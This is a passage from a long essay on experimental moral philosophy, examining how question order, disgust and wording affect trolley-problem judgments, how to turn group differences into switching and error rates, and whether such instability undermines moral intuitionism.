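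This makes it hard to interpret a small 2013 experiment by Tobia, Chapman and Stich, one of the few of this kind with professional philosophers. They exposed philosophers and students to Lysol, a disinfectant, and asked them to judge the morality of their own acts or somebody else's. According to Salvo and colleagues, Lysol raised the students' ratings in both cases, but among philosophers it raised ratings of their own acts and lowered ratings of other people's.

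At face value, training in philosophy changed how people responded to a smell but did not make them immune to it. That would fit the order experiments, in which philosophers shifted about as much as other people. But there was no obvious reason to expect this particular pattern, and it could easily have arisen by chance in a small experiment with four groups to compare. The experiment also tested cleanliness, so it cannot show whether philosophers resist disgust.

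### Disgust before trolley cases

Most of these experiments used acts that nearly everyone considers wrong, such as shoplifting or taking bribes. Sacrificial dilemmas would be a better test of whether disgust changes verdicts, because people disagree about them, but few researchers have used them in disgust experiments.

In a 2013 dissertation, Argo sat people at a filthy desk and asked them, in several dilemmas, whether it was acceptable to kill one person to save more. They answered yes or no, so a shift would have meant changed verdicts. Disgusted people objected more in the first experiment (*d* = 0.47, 92 people) and less in the second (*d* = −0.22, 76 people). In *Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally moderated by individual sensitivity* (2014), Ong, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues flashed pictures of disgusted faces too briefly for people to notice them. On average,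 this made people more willing to accept a sacrifice, the opposite of what the amplification hypothesis predicts. The effect depended on how easily a person feels disgust, and each group had fewer than 30 people.

Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (2023), in *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, had a much larger sample, 498 people in Japan. Half wrote about something that had made them feel sick, and the others about an ordinary day at home. Everyone then judged a set of acts, including the push in Footbridge. For the four hardest dilemmas together, the average rating was 25.0 out of 36 in the disgust group and 24.7 in the other group, where higher numbers mean more wrong. But the disgust task did not leave people any more disgusted than the neutral one, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of disgust. Disgust may still affect trolley verdicts, since none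 of these experiments both had a large sample and demonstrably disgusted its participants.

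## How to get from a shift in answers to a rate of error

Most experiments on order, time pressure and disgust compare the answers of two groups. To decide whether to trust an intuition, a philosopher needs to know how often a person would have judged differently under other conditions, and how often the judgment is wrong. Group results partly answer these questions, but they settle less than either side of the debate tends to assume.

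### Counting the judgments that depend on a frame

Demaree-Cotton proposed a simple way to estimate how often moral judgments depend on framing. A frame is any morally irrelevant feature of how someone presents a case, including its place in a series. She says a frame determines a person's judgment if changing only the frame would have led the person to an inconsistent judgment. Suppose that 90% of people call an act right under Frame A and 20% do so under Frame B. She reasons that of every 100 people who saw Frame A, 70 would have given the opposite answer under Frame B, so a randomly chosen judgment has a 70% chance of being determined by the frame.

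She designed the method to test Sinnott-Armstrong's argument that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable. The argument works only if frames change judgments often. He had cited experiments in which frames change some judgments, but he had not worked out how many.

Demaree-Cotton then applied the method to 30 framing effects from published studies. The percentages under the two frames differed by 20 points on average, so she concluded that about 80% of the judgments would have been the same under the other frame. For individual effects, this share ranges from 60% to 96%. Three of the four lowest shares come from the small Göttingen experiment with five trolley problems.

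She left out 12 comparisons whose differences were not statistically significant. The omission makes judgments look less stable than they were, since adding those comparisons raises the average from 80% to 84%. It also makes the average depend on sample size. A 19-point difference among ethics specialists is missing because there were few of them, while a 4-point difference in a much larger group is included.

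### What two percentages leave open

The method assumes that no individual shifts in the opposite direction from the group. If Frame A makes people in general more favourable to an act than Frame B does, then nobody who disapproves under Frame A would have approved under Frame B. Demaree-Cotton mentions this assumption only in an aside, but her figures depend on it.

Let *a* be the share of people who would approve under both frames, *x* the share who would approve only under Frame A, and *y* the share who would approve only under Frame B. Everyone else would disapprove under both. The experiment measures approval under each frame:

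p = a + x and q = a + y

The share who would switch is *s* = *x* + *y*, but the difference between the groups is *p* − *q* = *x* − *y*. The two are equal only if *y* is zero. Otherwise, switches in opposite directions offset each other, as they could in the time-pressure experiments.

The smallest possible value of *s* is therefore the difference between *p* and *q*. The largest occurs when as few people as possible approve under both frames. If *p* and *q* add up to less than 100%, that number can be zero, and *s* can be as high as p + q. If they add up to more, at least p + q − 1 of the people must approve under both, which limits *s* to 2 − p − q. Together:

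|p − q| ≤ s ≤ the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q

The table applies this to some familiar results. The last row gives the share of academics who rated Footbridge and Switch the same.

| Judgment | Under one frame | Under the other | Share who would switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demaree-Cotton's invented example | 90% | 20% | 70% to 90% |
| Italian law students accept turning the trolley in Switch | 94% | 78% | 16% to 28% |
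| The same students accept pushing the man in Footbridge | 46% | 48% | 2% to 94% |
| Academics rate the two cases the same | 24% | 45% | 21% to 69% |

The possible range for the share of people whose answer depends on the frame is narrow when nearly everyone gives the same answer under both frames, and very wide when a case divides people. Although the Footbridge result looks like good evidence that order makes no difference, the percentages are consistent with almost every student changing their answer. That is hard to believe, because nearly equal numbers of students would have to react to the order in opposite ways. But this judgment rests on an assumption about people that the experiment did not test.

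For Demaree-Cotton's 30 effects, the average share of people who would give the same answer under both frames could be from 31% to 80%. Her estimate of "about 80%" is the top of that range, so it should read "at most about 80%". The true share is probably nearer the top than the bottom, since most of these frames push answers in an obvious direction.

### Lives saved and lives lost

In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) make the related criticism that a difference between groups is not the probability that a frame determines a randomly chosen person's judgment, and that averages hide differences between people. Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote the paper, so it is partly a reply to a critic.

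McDonald and colleagues also ran a much larger survey of experiments that describe the same outcomes either as lives saved or as lives lost. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's original disease problem, published in 1981, 72% of people favoured a programme that would save 200 of 600 patients, but only 22% favoured it when it was described in terms of the 400 who would die. The survey covered 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, and the average effect was *d* = 0.50 in the experiments that compared separate groups.

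Publication bias has probably inflated that average. Suspiciously many results fall just past the threshold for statistical significance, and small studies with small effects are scarce. When McDonald and colleagues filled in 93 results that seemed to be missing, the average fell to 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). The same kind of correction reduced the average effect of disgust to about zero, so the evidence for the wording effect is stronger.

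McDonald and colleagues conclude that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests, but their averages do not support this. If people split evenly overall, a *d* of 0.50 corresponds to approval of roughly 60% under one wording and 40% under the other, and a *d* of 0.22 to roughly 55% and 45%. By Demaree-Cotton's method, about 80% of judgments would then stay the same in the first case and about 90% in the second, both at least as high as her own figure. The criticism of her method is stronger, and it applies equally to any percentage derived from their averages.

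The two surveys also cover different things. In Demaree-Cotton's, 26 of the 30 effects come from the order of cases, although McDonald and colleagues describe it as mainly about positive and negative wording. The other four come from changing the person who acts from "you" to "Jim" or "John", which she suspects is morally relevant, because you know more about your own motives than about Jim's. In McDonald and colleagues' survey, about 85% of the results come from the disease problem or a variant of it. The original problem asks which programme people favour, and Demaree-Cotton excluded questions like this because a preference is not necessarily a moral judgment. McDonald and colleagues' average is good evidence about choices between such programmes, but much weaker evidence about moral verdicts in general.

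### From switching to error

Suppose that a moral question has one right answer, and that people meet the two frames equally often. Someone who would switch is right under one frame and wrong under the other, and so is wrong half the time. Someone who would give the wrong answer under both frames is always wrong. If *w* is the share of people like that, the average rate of error is

s/2 + w

Since *w* cannot be negative, the error rate is at least half the share who would switch. For the academics, that share is at least 21%, so switching alone implies that at least 10.5% of their answers were wrong. If 69% would have switched, at least 34.5% were wrong.

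The same calculation shows that Demaree-Cotton's 80% does not measure reliability, although she describes such judgments as "80% reliable". If 20% of people would switch, the error rate is at least 10%, but it could be as high as 90%, because the 80% who would not switch could all be mistaken. If nobody would switch, it could be anything from zero to 100%.

The minimum also depends on how often people meet each frame. If they meet one frame only a tenth of the time, the guaranteed error falls to a tenth of *s*, because switchers could be right in the other nine cases out of ten, though they could also be wrong in those nine. Loop may be a lopsided case of this kind, since philosophers nearly always meet it after Switch. If the comparison with Switch misleads them, the rarity of the other order raises the error rate.

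Disagreement also reveals error, often more than order effects do. Averaged over the two orders, 34.5% of the academics rated the trolley cases the same. If there is one right answer for everybody, then either 34.5% or 65.5% of their answers were wrong, whatever share would have switched. But a confident person can always blame disagreement on the others. That is harder to do after learning that they would have given the other answer themselves if the questions had come in a different order. Even someone who denies that moral questions have true answers can object to forming opinions that depend on the order of the questions.

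All these figures concern one frame at a time, but a judgment outside the laboratory might depend on several. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of changing a judgment, there would be a 49% chance that at least one would change it. Demaree-Cotton raised this possibility but knew of no experiment on how frames combine, and McDonald and colleagues still list that question as open.

### Showing both frames to the same people

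An experimenter has to test the same people under both frames to find out how many would switch. *Moral framing effects within subjects* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) argues that comparisons between groups cannot accurately estimate how much framing affects moral judgments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four kinds of framing effect on the same participants and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

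They also state that all earlier work on moral framing had compared separate groups. That is too strong, because McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles that had shown the same people both wordings, with an average *d* of 0.67. This number is on a different scale from the 0.50, because it divides the average change by how much people's changes vary, while the 0.50 divides the average difference by how much their ratings vary. Neither number gives the share of people who switched.

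In *Moral preference reversals*, some people rated acts one at a time and others compared them side by side. People who rated the acts separately judged killing one person directly to save many to be worse than killing one person indirectly to save a few. People who compared the acts ranked them the other way, and the ranking also reversed when the same people did both tasks. At least one of the two rankings must be wrong. A side-by-side comparison probably makes the number of lives easier to notice, so the reversal could come from people learning something, as with some order effects.

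*Fallible but improvable* (2026) gives figures for individuals. In its largest experiment, 1,313 people rated five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent, and they gave the two cases different ratings in 62% of the pairs. This is much higher than Demaree-Cotton's 20%, but it counts every difference on a six-point scale, and the average gap was only about one point per pair. Many people must have given the same verdict twice, with more or less conviction.

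Andow (2016) argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing creates a problem for moral philosophy if it changes how strong an intuition is, even where the verdict stays the same. A philosopher who rejects a theory because it permits something abhorrent relies on the strength of the reaction as well as the verdict.

When the participants judged the cases again, they gave equal ratings in 46% of the pairs that had been inconsistent and widened the gap in 7%. They removed the inconsistency more often when both cases were on one screen (52%) than when they again appeared separately (38%). Luck would make some inconsistent answers match on a second attempt, but it cannot explain the whole improvement, because the total gap over all the pairs fell from 5.2 points to 3.2. The participants may have become more consistent because they thought harder about the cases, or because they guessed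 that the researchers were looking for matching answers.

An experiment that shows people both frames will miss some of the switching that would happen in ordinary life, because anyone who notices that the two cases are the same can make their answers match. Leaving a week between the frames makes this less likely, but people may change their answers during the week for reasons unrelated to the frame.

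### The same dilemmas a week later

Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, measured how often people change their answers when the frame stays the same. He and Sinnott-Armstrong gave people in Britain and the United States six dilemmas and asked whether someone should sacrifice one person in each. Answers ran from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not"), with 4 meaning "neither". After 6 to 8 days, the same people judged the same dilemmas in the same order. The researchers changed only the characters' names, to make the stories harder to recognise.

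After the researchers excluded people who failed an attention test, 288 remained. The correlation between their two sets of ratings averaged 0.66 over the six dilemmas, where 1 would mean the first week's ratings predicted the second week's perfectly and 0 would mean they did not help at all. The table gives the results for the 241 people who also completed a third round. A reversal is a change from one side of the midpoint to the other.

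| Dilemma | Correlation | Changed their rating | Reversed their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a surgical patient to give five others his organs | 0.66 | 28% | 6% |
| Push a man in front of a runaway railway car (Footbridge) | 0.74 | 44% | 11% |
| Smother a crying baby to stop soldiers finding a hidden group | 0.74 | 52% | 11% |
| Draw a shark away from five swimmers towards one | 0.62 | 55% | 17% |
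| Kill one hostage so that the others can escape | 0.64 | 55% | 17% |
| Divert poisonous gas from five workers to one | 0.58 | 56% | 20% |

On average, 14% of people reversed their verdict on a given dilemma. Reversals are easier to connect with error than correlations, which psychologists usually use to summarise stability. The surgeon and hostage cases have almost the same correlation, yet people reversed nearly three times as often in the hostage case. If each dilemma has one right answer, a 14% reversal rate means at least 7% of the answers were wrong, by the same calculation as before.

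In the shark and gas cases, as in Switch, the one person's death is a side effect. People reversed their answers more often in the shark and gas cases than in Footbridge, and order also affects Switch more than Footbridge. People may hold weaker opinions about side-effect cases, which would make those opinions easier to change by any means, although the hostage case was just as unstable as the shark case.

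Helzer and colleagues had already reported a correlation of 0.66 in 2017, from yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas that people judged twice, at least eight days apart. They described the judgments as highly consistent. They correlated each person's average answer over all five dilemmas, and averaging cancels out some of the changes, so people's answers to single dilemmas were probably less stable than 0.66 suggests. The matching figures therefore do not show that people were equally stable in the two studies.

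The problem does not seem to come from the strangeness of the dilemmas either. Rehren compared responses to them with those of 127 people who had judged general moral statements on subjects such as inherited wealth and cruelty to animals. Between 13% and 20% of these people, depending on the subject, reversed their answers over two and a half years. However, that interval was much longer than the one for the dilemmas, and as far as Rehren could tell, nobody had checked whether these people were paying attention.

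A reversal would be no cause for concern if the person had found a good reason for it, so Rehren checked whether changes lasted. Someone convinced by an argument should usually stay convinced. But people who had reversed between the first and second rounds had about five to eight times the odds of reversing between the second and third, depending on the analysis, compared with those who had not. People who scored high on willingness to revise their beliefs were no more likely to reverse. About 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and they accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals.

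Good reasons are an unlikely explanation for most of the reversals, but these results don't rule them out. Rehren points out that someone might change an answer after reflection and change it back after reflecting further, and people often don't know why they changed their mind. Many of these people may have been undecided, but their answers didn't just shift slightly around the midpoint, because the average reversal covered 3.6 points on the seven-point scale.

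The retest also bears on a question that Demaree-Cotton could not answer, which is whether a 20% framing effect means that everyone is vulnerable a fifth of the time or that a fifth of people are vulnerable every time. In the retest, 46% of people did not reverse on any of the six dilemmas. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, about 40% would have reversed on none. If the same 14% of people had reversed every time, 86% would have reversed on none. Instability over time therefore affects most people to some degree, and few can safely assume they are exempt. Susceptibility to framing may follow a different pattern.

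These reversals make experiments with both frames harder to interpret. If 25% of people gave different verdicts under two frames a week apart, the change of frame would not explain all of those differences, since perhaps 14% would have changed their answer anyway. The experiment needs another group that gives verdicts under the same frame twice, and only the difference between the two groups is evidence that the frame matters. Even that difference can understate the frame's effect, because switching frames may also stop some people from changing a verdict they would otherwise have changed.

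## How much an unstable intuition should count

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008) that no moral intuition is justified without independent support, and many of the philosophical replies to these experiments address his argument.

### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

His target is intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified non-inferentially, meaning that a person can be justified in holding them without being able to infer them from anything else they believe. Thomas (2008), in *The Non-moral Basis of Cognitive Biases of Moral Intuitions*, explains why intuitionists want such beliefs. If every moral belief needed support from another justified belief, the supporting belief would need support too, and so on without end. Intuitionists stop the regress by denying that every moral belief needs this support.

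In slightly simplified form, the argument that Demaree-Cotton quotes runs as follows.

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, those intuitions are not justified without inferential confirmation.
2. Where moral intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
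4. People ought to know that premise 3 is true.
5. Therefore, moral intuitions in those circumstances are not justified without inferential confirmation.

Thomas illustrates the first premise with cars. Suppose advertisements often convince people that a Ford will start when it won't. A woman who ought to know this shouldn't simply trust her feeling that a particular Ford will start, but she can confirm it by recalling that she has started the car many times. She can then infer from that evidence that the car will start, so her belief is justified inferentially.

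The fourth premise limits the argument to people who could know about the evidence. Hermann (2017), in *Sinnott-Armstrong’s Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism*, notes that Sinnott-Armstrong's examples of uninformed believers are children and medieval peasants. So a child might be justified in believing something on intuition alone and lose that justification by growing up and reading psychology, just as someone loses a justification by learning that a thermometer is faulty.

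The five steps cover only circumstances in which framing effects occur, but Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that "no moral intuitions are justified noninferentially". The extra step, quoted in the lecture notes *Framing Effects*, is that people who know the evidence should assign a large probability of error to moral intuitions in general. They should then apply that probability to each of their own intuitions until they have a special reason to think a particular intuition is less likely to be wrong.

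### When a frame settles the verdict

Demaree-Cotton mainly objects to the second premise, because a frame can influence judgments without changing many verdicts. She would replace it with the claim that intuitions are unreliable if a frame is sufficiently likely to determine them. The third premise would then have to be that frames are this likely to determine intuitions in many circumstances, which is why she tried to count the judgments they change.

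If one frame can produce a verdict and another can produce its opposite, people are right just half the time only if the frames always have these effects. She suspects that the original premise is attractive because people make the simple mistake of overlooking this condition.

Sinnott-Armstrong does not set an exact limit on acceptable error, but he says a belief is not justified if it is reasonable to give it a 45% chance of being false. Demaree-Cotton compares this with her estimate that about 80% of judgments would survive a change of frame, and suggests that 80% is good enough for initial justification. The comparison mixes stability with reliability, and 80% is the most favourable reading of her data. Still, framing evidence alone falls well short of establishing a 45% error rate. To guarantee that much error, 90% of people would have to change their judgment between two equally common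 frames.

McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, say that how much unreliability is too much depends on what is at stake, and that moral mistakes can break apart families and societies. Demaree-Cotton had earlier suggested that we might tolerate more unreliability if framing only made people condemn acts they would otherwise permit, since it would not lead them to approve of wrongdoing. But in Switch, someone who wrongly condemns turning the trolley would let five people die.

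Joshua May defended moral judgment on similar grounds in his 2018 book *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, arguing that framing effects change only a minority of moral judgments, and in small ways. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute his estimates and argue that framing would be a problem for moral judgment even if they were correct. One possible reason is that people usually cannot tell which of their judgments are affected, so they have some reason to be less confident in all of them. In his reply, *Defending optimistic rationalism* (2019), May describes his optimism as cautious and only of the "glass half full" kind, which is compatible with a modest loss of confidence.

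May and his critics both treat dependence on an irrelevant factor as a sign of a defective process. Demaree-Cotton disagrees in *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, arguing that it matters how the factor has its effect. For example, a student may be persuaded by a good argument that she would not have heard from further back in the lecture hall. Where she sits has no bearing on ethics, but there is nothing wrong with being persuaded by a good argument. Similarly, people could notice something about Switch because they read Footbridge first, so anyone who uses an order effect to discredit a judgment has to explain how the effect works.

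### From dilemmas to clear cases

Most of the experiments use cases that people find difficult. Russ Shafer-Landau, an intuitionist, replies that no change of wording or context would alter his belief that it is wrong to torture, humiliate and rape a child for pleasure. Demaree-Cotton thinks the evidence gives this reply some support. Outside ethics, framing effects shrink or disappear when people have strong attitudes or a personal stake in the question. She therefore expects ordinary moral convictions to be more stable than verdicts on dilemmas, but says researchers still need to confirm this. Hebert (2013), in *Sinnott-Armstrong on intuitionism*, also denies that the three studies Sinnott-Armstrong cited show all moral intuitions to be unreliable.

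Sinnott-Armstrong answered with an analogy about wine in a longer version of the argument, published in 2011, which Hermann sets out. Suppose 60% of the wine sold in California was made there, and you buy a glass in California knowing nothing else about it. You should think it 60% likely that the wine is Californian. If you learn that it came from a shop where 99% of the wine is Italian, you should change your estimate. Tasting it should make no difference unless you have the experience to tell where wines come from. He thinks we should treat moral beliefs the same way: start with the error rate for moral beliefs in general, and revise our estimate when we learn that a belief belongs to a class less prone to error.

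He accepts that the belief that torturing a child is wrong belongs to a safer class, because hardly anyone disputes it and it stays the same across moods and contexts. But he says that this information makes the belief safe, so the belief still needs inferential confirmation. This is a large concession, because even if he is right that the belief needs such confirmation, experiments on trolley problems give nobody a reason to doubt it.

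Hermann's best objection is that the moral believer, unlike the wine buyer, has no percentage to work from. The experiments show what can interfere with moral judgment, but researchers have not measured what share of all moral beliefs is false, and they have no agreed list of moral beliefs to sample from. An error rate for verdicts on trolley cases, even if we had one, would tell us little about our beliefs on torture or promises.

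Hermann also finds it odd to treat one's own beliefs like a glass of untasted wine. You might know nothing about the wine except where you bought it, but if you believe that a state should not build a wall to keep refugees out, you know more about that belief than that it is moral. This is true, but you can still ask how often such beliefs turn out to be wrong. She accepts that the question makes sense in special circumstances, such as when people learn that a hypnotist made them feel disgust at certain words. Order effects are harder to treat as special, because everyone meets moral cases in some order.

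Her last objection draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone who doubted that torturing a child for fun is wrong would have no moral standards left to settle the doubt with. She concludes that such beliefs are beyond justification, so the intuitionists are also wrong to call them justified. This explains why it would be bizarre to offer reasons for these beliefs, but it does not show that beliefs people cannot seriously doubt are true, since many people in slaveholding societies were just as certain that slavery was acceptable.

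Other intuitionists trust a different kind of judgment. W. D. Ross thought we can know which facts count for or against an act, but not which act is right overall. Philip Stratton-Lake argues that framing may change people's verdicts on a trolley case without changing their view that killing someone counts against an act and saving five counts in its favour.

In *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008) found that people are less likely to call turning the trolley permissible when the person at the switch is "you" than when it is someone else. Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, tested whether this change also affects judgments about what counts for or against the act. It made no detectable difference in the first two experiments, with 199 and 204 people.

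But these judgments of relevance were less secure than Stratton-Lake expected. In the first experiment, about a quarter of people did not agree that the bystander's death counted against the act. In the second, which used two trolley cases, 17% agreed in only one case that the death counted against acting, and 20% agreed in only one that saving the five counted in favour. Some participants may have thought the question was about the overall verdict. Even if judgments of relevance are stable, they do not settle Footbridge, because both sides can agree on what counts for and against the push but disagree about which matters more.

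Thomas offers a different defence, arguing that framing often changes people's beliefs about the facts of a case, which then changes their moral verdicts. If people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, as Mandel suggests, they can correct the mistake by checking the number. He thinks the resulting moral intuition would still be non-inferential, because nobody can infer a moral conclusion from facts alone. Changes in factual belief could explain some wording effects, and perhaps the order effect on whether the Italian law students described turning the trolley as intentional killing. The defence helps less when people agree on every fact and still give different verdicts.

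### The comparison with perception

Horne and Livengood's objection, that order also affects perception and memory, extends to other framing effects. In an example from *Framing Effects*, people's judgments of an object's distance can depend on whether someone else in the scene could interact with it. Nobody concludes from this that people cannot tell by looking whether a cup is within reach. The notes suggest treating framing effects on moral judgments much like those on judgments of distance or monetary value.

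The comparison counts against the second premise as Sinnott-Armstrong wrote it, but not against Demaree-Cotton's version. It is also limited, because our confidence in eyesight rests partly on a long record of checks, and moral intuitions have no comparable record. We can check a judgment of distance with a tape measure, for example, and find out how large the errors are and when they occur. Perception therefore shows that a trustworthy source can be open to irrelevant influences, but not that moral intuition is such a source.

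### Clearing an intuition of suspicion

Suppose someone studies the experiments and decides that framing effects are too weak to undermine their belief that turning the trolley is wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong would say that the belief now depends on an inference. *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* (Ballantyne and Thurow, 2013) presents his argument as a dilemma. If people have no reason to think their moral beliefs are reliably formed, those beliefs are unjustified. If they do have a reason, it supports the beliefs, so the beliefs are not justified without inference. Ballantyne and Thurow deny that this argument defeats intuitionism.

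Demaree-Cotton thinks people who argue this way confuse supporting a belief with removing a defeater, which is a reason to stop trusting the belief's source. Suppose a wall looks red, and someone tells you that a red lamp may be shining on it. You check and find ordinary daylight. You needed to check, but daylight is not evidence that the wall is red. You believe it is red because you can see it. Similarly, the size of framing effects is not evidence about whether turning a trolley is wrong. It can only remove a reason to distrust the intuition.

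One possible reply is that someone who knows their intuitions are usually right can infer from their intuition that an act is wrong that it probably is. But by Sinnott-Armstrong's 2008 definition, a belief is inferential only if it is justified *only* because the person can make such an inference, and an intuitionist can say that the original intuition still justifies the belief. The 2011 version depends instead on whether the person must be disposed to accept something that supports the belief. A checked intuition may well be inferential by that test, but so is your belief about the wall, and nobody trusts eyesight less because of that.

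### How far an intuition should change your mind

Whether a belief counts as justified is a yes-or-no question, but intuitions can be good or bad evidence to any degree. A simple model shows how much difference reliability makes. Suppose an act is either wrong or not, and a person's intuition is correct with probability *r* in both cases. The model is symmetric, because the person is no more likely to condemn an innocent act than to excuse a wrong one. If they have the intuition that the act is wrong, then by Bayes' rule:

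odds that it is wrong afterwards = odds beforehand × r / (1 − r)

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. An intuition that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and one that is right 90% of the time multiplies them by 9. The table shows how confident you should be in the claim after counting the intuition.

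| How often the intuition is right | Odds multiplied by | If you began at 10% | If you began at 50% | If you began at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 55% | 1.2 | 12% | 55% | 92% |
| 80% | 4 | 31% | 80% | 97% |
| 90% | 9 | 50% | 90% | 99% |

Sinnott-Armstrong's example of an unjustified belief, with a 45% chance of error, corresponds to the second row. An intuition that is right 55% of the time still provides weak evidence. But even if an intuition that an act is wrong is right 90% of the time, it should leave you undecided if you had good reason beforehand to think the act 90% likely to be permissible.

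Instability limits how much an intuition can count. If a share *s* of people would switch verdicts between two equally common frames, the probability *r* that a verdict is correct can be at most 1 − s/2, so a verdict can multiply the odds by at most (2 − s)/s. That maximum is 9 with 20% switching and 3 with 50%. A low switching rate doesn't guarantee a high *r*, because the people who never switch could all be wrong.

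Checking a verdict under both frames can make it stronger evidence. Suppose 20% of people would switch, 10% would be wrong under both frames and 70% would be right under both. A verdict from a random person under one frame is right 80% of the time and multiplies the odds by 4. Among people who give the same verdict under both frames, 70 are right for every 10 who are wrong, so their verdict multiplies the odds by 7. A verdict from someone who switches should not change the odds. The check helps only if people judge the case afresh the second time instead of repeating their first answer.

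The symmetric model will mislead if a frame pushes people mainly in one direction. Suppose, with invented figures, that people who have just read Footbridge condemn 95% of the wrong acts they judge next, but also 40% of the permissible ones. Their condemnation then multiplies the odds that an act is wrong by only about 2.4 (0.95/0.40), while their approval multiplies the odds that it is permissible by 12 (0.60/0.05). So if Footbridge makes people too ready to condemn, approval of Switch straight after it is better evidence than disapproval.

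### Strong feelings and long arguments

People also differ in how strongly they hold an intuition. Andow imagines two people who agree that it is wrong to claim benefits without being legally entitled to them and that the state should help people with certain disabilities. One feels strongly about the first and weakly about the second, and the other does the reverse. Despite agreeing, they will probably design very different benefits systems. Even a temporary change in an intuition's strength could have lasting effects, for instance if a student dismisses a position in one seminar and never returns to it.

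Andow suggests that if intuitions give reliable verdicts but framing distorts their strength, philosophers could rely on the verdicts and ignore the strength. He doubts that they could fully do this, because people often weigh intuitions without noticing. Ignoring strength would also discard useful information if strong intuitions are right more often. Studies have found that people's verdicts are more stable when they are more confident about a case. Andow points out that this could happen even if framing moved strong and weak intuitions equally, because a weak one needs a smaller push to cross the midpoint. Whatever the explanation, a verdict that switches less often has a higher maximum weight, which is some reason to keep a rough distinction between strong and weak intuitions.

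Small doubts matter more when an argument depends on several intuitions. If an argument has five independent premises, each 90% likely to be true, the probability that all five are true is 59%. At 80% each, it is 33%. For a 90% chance that all five are true, each must be about 98% likely. If the premises are not independent, the probability at 90% each can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. If a premise is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the argument does not support it.

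When each intuition supports the conclusion on its own, five independent intuitions that are each right 90% of the time multiply the odds of the conclusion by 9⁵, or about 59,000. A philosopher with five moderately reliable intuitions should therefore prefer an argument in which each supports the conclusion separately to one that fails if any of them is wrong. But the figure of 59,000 requires the intuitions to be independent, and if all five come from variants of one trolley case that the philosopher read in a single afternoon, they may share the same mistake.

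### When agreement adds weight

Agreement can turn weak individual judgments into strong evidence. Suppose each person is right 60% of the time, so one verdict that an act is wrong multiplies the odds that it is wrong by 1.5. If 60 people call the act wrong and 40 disagree, 40 verdicts on each side cancel and 20 remain. If everyone's errors are independent, those 20 multiply the odds by 1.5 to the 20th power, which is more than 3,000.

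A shared bias can remove nearly all the benefit of asking many people. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something about a question leads almost everyone to condemn an act whether or not it is wrong. Without that bias, a large enough crowd would almost always get the answer right. If the act is wrong, a majority will almost certainly condemn it, but if the act is permissible, there is still about a 10% chance that a majority will. Condemnation by a majority therefore multiplies the odds that the act is wrong by at most about 10, however large the crowd.

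Agreement is most useful when those who agree have been exposed to different influences. A tired annotator and a distracted one will make mistakes on different cases, so their errors tend to cancel out. If everyone reads Footbridge before Switch, a larger sample will only measure the effect of that order more precisely. Presenting the cases in both orders helps reveal the problem. Most of the Italian law students accepted turning the trolley whichever order they read the cases in, so the order did not decide the majority verdict. In Göttingen it did, and the two groups together split 25 to 25 on turning the train, so in this model their answers give no reason to favour either verdict.

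Agreement among philosophers is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they read the same papers and often meet the cases in the same order. People from different cultures share fewer influences, so their agreement is stronger evidence. Local custom or a particular philosophical education is unlikely to explain why Switch, Loop and Footbridge had the same ranking in all 42 countries surveyed. A bias common to all humans could still explain it, such as a tendency to overlook a death that is a side effect of a rescue.

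## Whether the effects favour one moral theory over another

If all moral intuitions deserve less weight, the evidence for both consequentialism and deontology is weaker. Suppose these are the only two theories, they are equally likely at first, and three independent intuitions count against consequentialism and one against deontology. If each intuition is right 80% of the time, it multiplies the odds of the theory it supports by 4, so the odds are 16 to 1 for deontology. If all four are right only 60% of the time, the odds for deontology fall to 2.25 to 1. If only the three against consequentialism fall to 60% and the other stays at 80%, the odds are about 1.2 to 1 for consequentialism.

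In this example, the lead narrows if all intuitions lose weight, and it reverses only if some lose more than others. Peter Singer and Joshua Greene argue that the loss is selective, and that we should discard the intuitions that forbid sacrificing people.

### The argument against refusing to sacrifice

Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, drew on Greene's early brain scans in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). He argues that for most of human history people lived in small groups and could hurt each other only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so they evolved a quick emotional reaction against such violence. The thought of pushing a man off a bridge triggers this reaction, but throwing a switch does not, because our ancestors never met anything like it. Singer sees no moral significance in the fact that one way of killing was "possible a million years ago" and the other was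 not. He concludes that Switch and Footbridge very probably do not differ in any way that matters morally, and that we should push the man because one death is a lesser tragedy than five.

Greene (2008), in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, also offers an explanation of why deontological theories exist. People readily invent reasons for things they did for other reasons. In one experiment, researchers showed a snow scene to one hemisphere of a patient whose brain hemispheres could not communicate, and his left hand picked out a picture of a shovel. The hemisphere that controls speech had seen only a chicken claw, so he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Greene thinks deontologists do something similar. They feel that pushing the man is out of the question, and they explain the feeling by saying that he has a right not to be pushed.

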